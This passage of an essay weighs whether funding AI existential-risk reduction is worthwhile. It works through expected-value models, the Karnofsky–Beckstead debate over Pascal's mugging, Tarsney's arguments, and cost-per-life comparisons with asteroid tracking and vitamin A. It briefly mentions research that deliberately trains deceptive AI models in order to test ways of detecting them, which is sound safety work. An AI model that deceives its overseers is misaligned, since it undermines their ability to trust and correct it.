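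For a large project to prevent an AI catastrophe, the default settings give a 97.3 per cent chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70 per cent chance of being good, and a bad effect is 30 per cent as large as a good one. In the formula, q is 0.027, s is 0.7, and h is 0.3 times g. The bracket is therefore 0.61g, and the expected benefit is about 1.6 per cent of the benefit of certain success.

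Nearly all of this sixtyfold reduction comes from doubt about influence. This is consistent with the earlier result about direction because these settings describe a single project. Rethink Priorities thought it implausible that any one project, even a billion-dollar one, would remove a significant part of a threat. A single project could have a 2.7 per cent chance of making a difference even if many governments acting together had a very good chance, so the model's figure should not be used as the chance that anyone can steer the transition.

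When the model allows for a long future, its estimate of the value of a project to reduce existential risk swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, and becomes stable only after billions of simulated histories. Suppose, for example, that the project changes the outcome in only three of a run's 150,000 histories, that all three matter equally, and that each has a 60 per cent chance of going well. Bad outcomes will then outnumber good ones in about 35 per cent of runs, even though the project's true expected value is positive. People would see only one real transition, which would give them even less evidence than a single run about whether their policy had been wise.

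The model's most worrying limitation is that it draws each quantity independently. Rethink Priorities points out that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. One is worth 1 and has an s of 0.9, while the other is worth 100 and has an s of 0.45. Multiplying the averages gives a benefit of about 18, but the correct figure is −4.6, because the project is more likely to do harm than good in the more valuable future. Nobody has shown that efforts to steer superintelligence follow this pattern, but an analyst who estimates V, q and s separately would miss the pattern if it existed.

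### Karnofsky's doubts and Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky expressed most of these doubts between 2010 and 2012, when he helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and people kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he agreed that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but he had heard of no project aimed directly at existential risk that he thought would improve humanity's chances more than negligibly. It bothered him that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff. Another commenter asked what would happen if a charity set out to prevent the end of life and caused it instead.

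Karnofsky compared giving to such projects with falling for Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward in return. Whatever tiny probability you assign to his keeping the promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Critics say AI safety supporters do something similar when they multiply an astronomical V by a probability that nobody can check.

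Karnofsky would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He objected to small probabilities only when he had no sense of them except that they were very low, and could not think of a number small enough to justify refusing.

Beckstead gave two replies in the same discussion. First, a single vote in an American swing state has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point would lower it by one in a billion on average, and he thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly do that much. Second, people who cannot name a probability can often name a minimum. Someone with no idea how the copper market will do over thirty years may still be confident that it has at least a one-in-a-thousand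 chance of doing very well.

Karnofsky answered that he could not put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any threshold. Someone confident that it exceeded 0.01 per cent would reasonably reach a different conclusion. He was judging one organisation's plan, so his answer does not show that the chance of steering superintelligence by any means is too small to consider.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, also argued that the institute's arguments, if accepted, would raise the risk of a catastrophe instead of lowering it. The institute wanted to work out a mathematical theory of a "Friendly" AI before anyone built one. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory, the chance of a disastrous outcome would exceed 90 per cent, because "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He thought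 tools that only display their results would be safer than agents that act on them, and that the institute was encouraging people to build agents. In terms of the formula, he put s below one half for this plan, so by his estimate more money would have made a catastrophe more likely.

He still considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He rejected the claim that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that prominent people at the institute rejected it too.

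By 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects he was excited about, such as training deceptive models on purpose and testing ways to detect them. People can now tell whether many such projects have succeeded, which is the kind of feedback he thought the institute's plan lacked in 2012. He also said that if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. So he thinks people have much more influence by working on safety inside a company than by leaving. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial interest in that view.

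The charge of mugging is strongest against estimates that depend on a vast future. In an example from Tarsney, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million. Those two assumptions make $1 million spent against extinction worth at least 47 times as much as the same sum spent on vitamin A, but nearly all of the gain comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. An anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that an even larger future, in which people capture most of the energy of whole stars, might deserve a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought such a low probability was overconfident, but no evidence can settle their disagreement.

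Tarsney's earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), proposes that people may ignore tiny probabilities unless one option stochastically dominates the other. An option does this if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Because people are extremely uncertain how much value the universe contains regardless of what they do, a small chance of an enormous gain can improve the odds at every level. Tarsney thinks this probably requires even opponents of mugging to favour reducing extinction risk when it has the higher expected value, though he regards cases like his example as borderline.

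A proposal to steer the transition doesn't have to depend on probabilities like these. If several governments together have a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, their attempt resembles ordinary insurance. One donor contributes very little to that chance, but the same is true of one voter in an election.

### Asteroids, vitamin A and other uses of the money

In the 2013 discussion under Muehlhauser and Sinick's introduction to their project, a sceptical reader said he might reconsider if he had a convincing argument that MIRI's research could reduce the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Another commenter replied that this was an absurdly high standard, like refusing to donate to malaria relief unless each dollar prevents 1,000 cases. Governments had spent about $100 million on tracking asteroids, which removed at most a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At that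 price, removing a 9 per cent risk would be worth $9 trillion.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a huge reduction in risk before acting. But the sceptic also had "extremely low confidence" that any intervention would move the risk from AI in the right direction, and the comparison with asteroids does not answer that doubt, because hardly anyone worries that a telescope will make an impact more likely. Asteroid tracking may also have been poor value, in which case its cost is a bad guide to what governments should pay for anything else.

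Comparing costs per life helps with that last problem and doesn't require an astronomical V. With 8 billion people alive, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction saves 8,000 lives on average, so asteroid tracking cost at least $12,500 per life saved. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce the total risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 80 million lives on average, at $1,250 per life, compared with $3,000 per life for vitamin A.

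If Todd's figure already allows for failure and backfire, it needs no further discount. If it assumes that every push goes the right way, and if gains and harms are equal in size, then an s of 0.7 raises the cost to $3,125 a life, slightly more than vitamin A. An s of 0.55 raises it to $12,500, the same as asteroid tracking, and 0.51 raises it to $62,500. For somebody who counts only people alive today, moderate doubt about direction can therefore determine whether the work is a better use of money than the alternatives. Todd's estimate is also rough and covers every cause of extinction, so work on AI alone might cost much more or much less.

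Counting future people makes the case less fragile. If r is 0.2 per cent and the population stays at 8 billion, preventing extinction preserves about 4 trillion years of life on average, roughly 17 times the 240 billion years that people alive today would have at 30 years each. The cost per 30 years of life falls to about $750 when s is 0.55, well below the figure for vitamin A, but is still $3,750 when s is 0.51. A small difference in confidence about direction would therefore matter more than most arguments about the distant future.

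But a donor who counts the distant effects of AI work should also count those of vitamin A supplements. Like Greaves's bednets, the supplements have a better-tested near-term effect than AI work, but their total effect may be just as uncertain. Tarsney adds that a general doubt about whether well-meaning people can change the world lowers the value of near-term and long-term projects alike, so it should not change which looks better.

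A doubt is a reason to move money elsewhere only if it applies more strongly to superintelligence than to other causes. Rivalry between laboratories and the lack of any earlier transition to learn from raise doubts of this kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe may also make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. Those doubts lower V instead of q or s, but they affect the comparison in the same way.

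Even then, a donor need not move all the money. Rethink Priorities, in announcing a fund that gives to several causes, argues for spreading donations because models are imperfect and extra money does less good as a cause receives more. Under Kwa's logarithmic returns, a donor does the most good by giving to each cause in proportion to its size multiplied by its tractability. Amy's larger cause would get 99.7 per cent of the money if both causes were equally tractable, and still 75 per cent if Bernard is right that it is 100 times less tractable. But a cause should get nothing, however large it is, if extra work on it does more harm than good.
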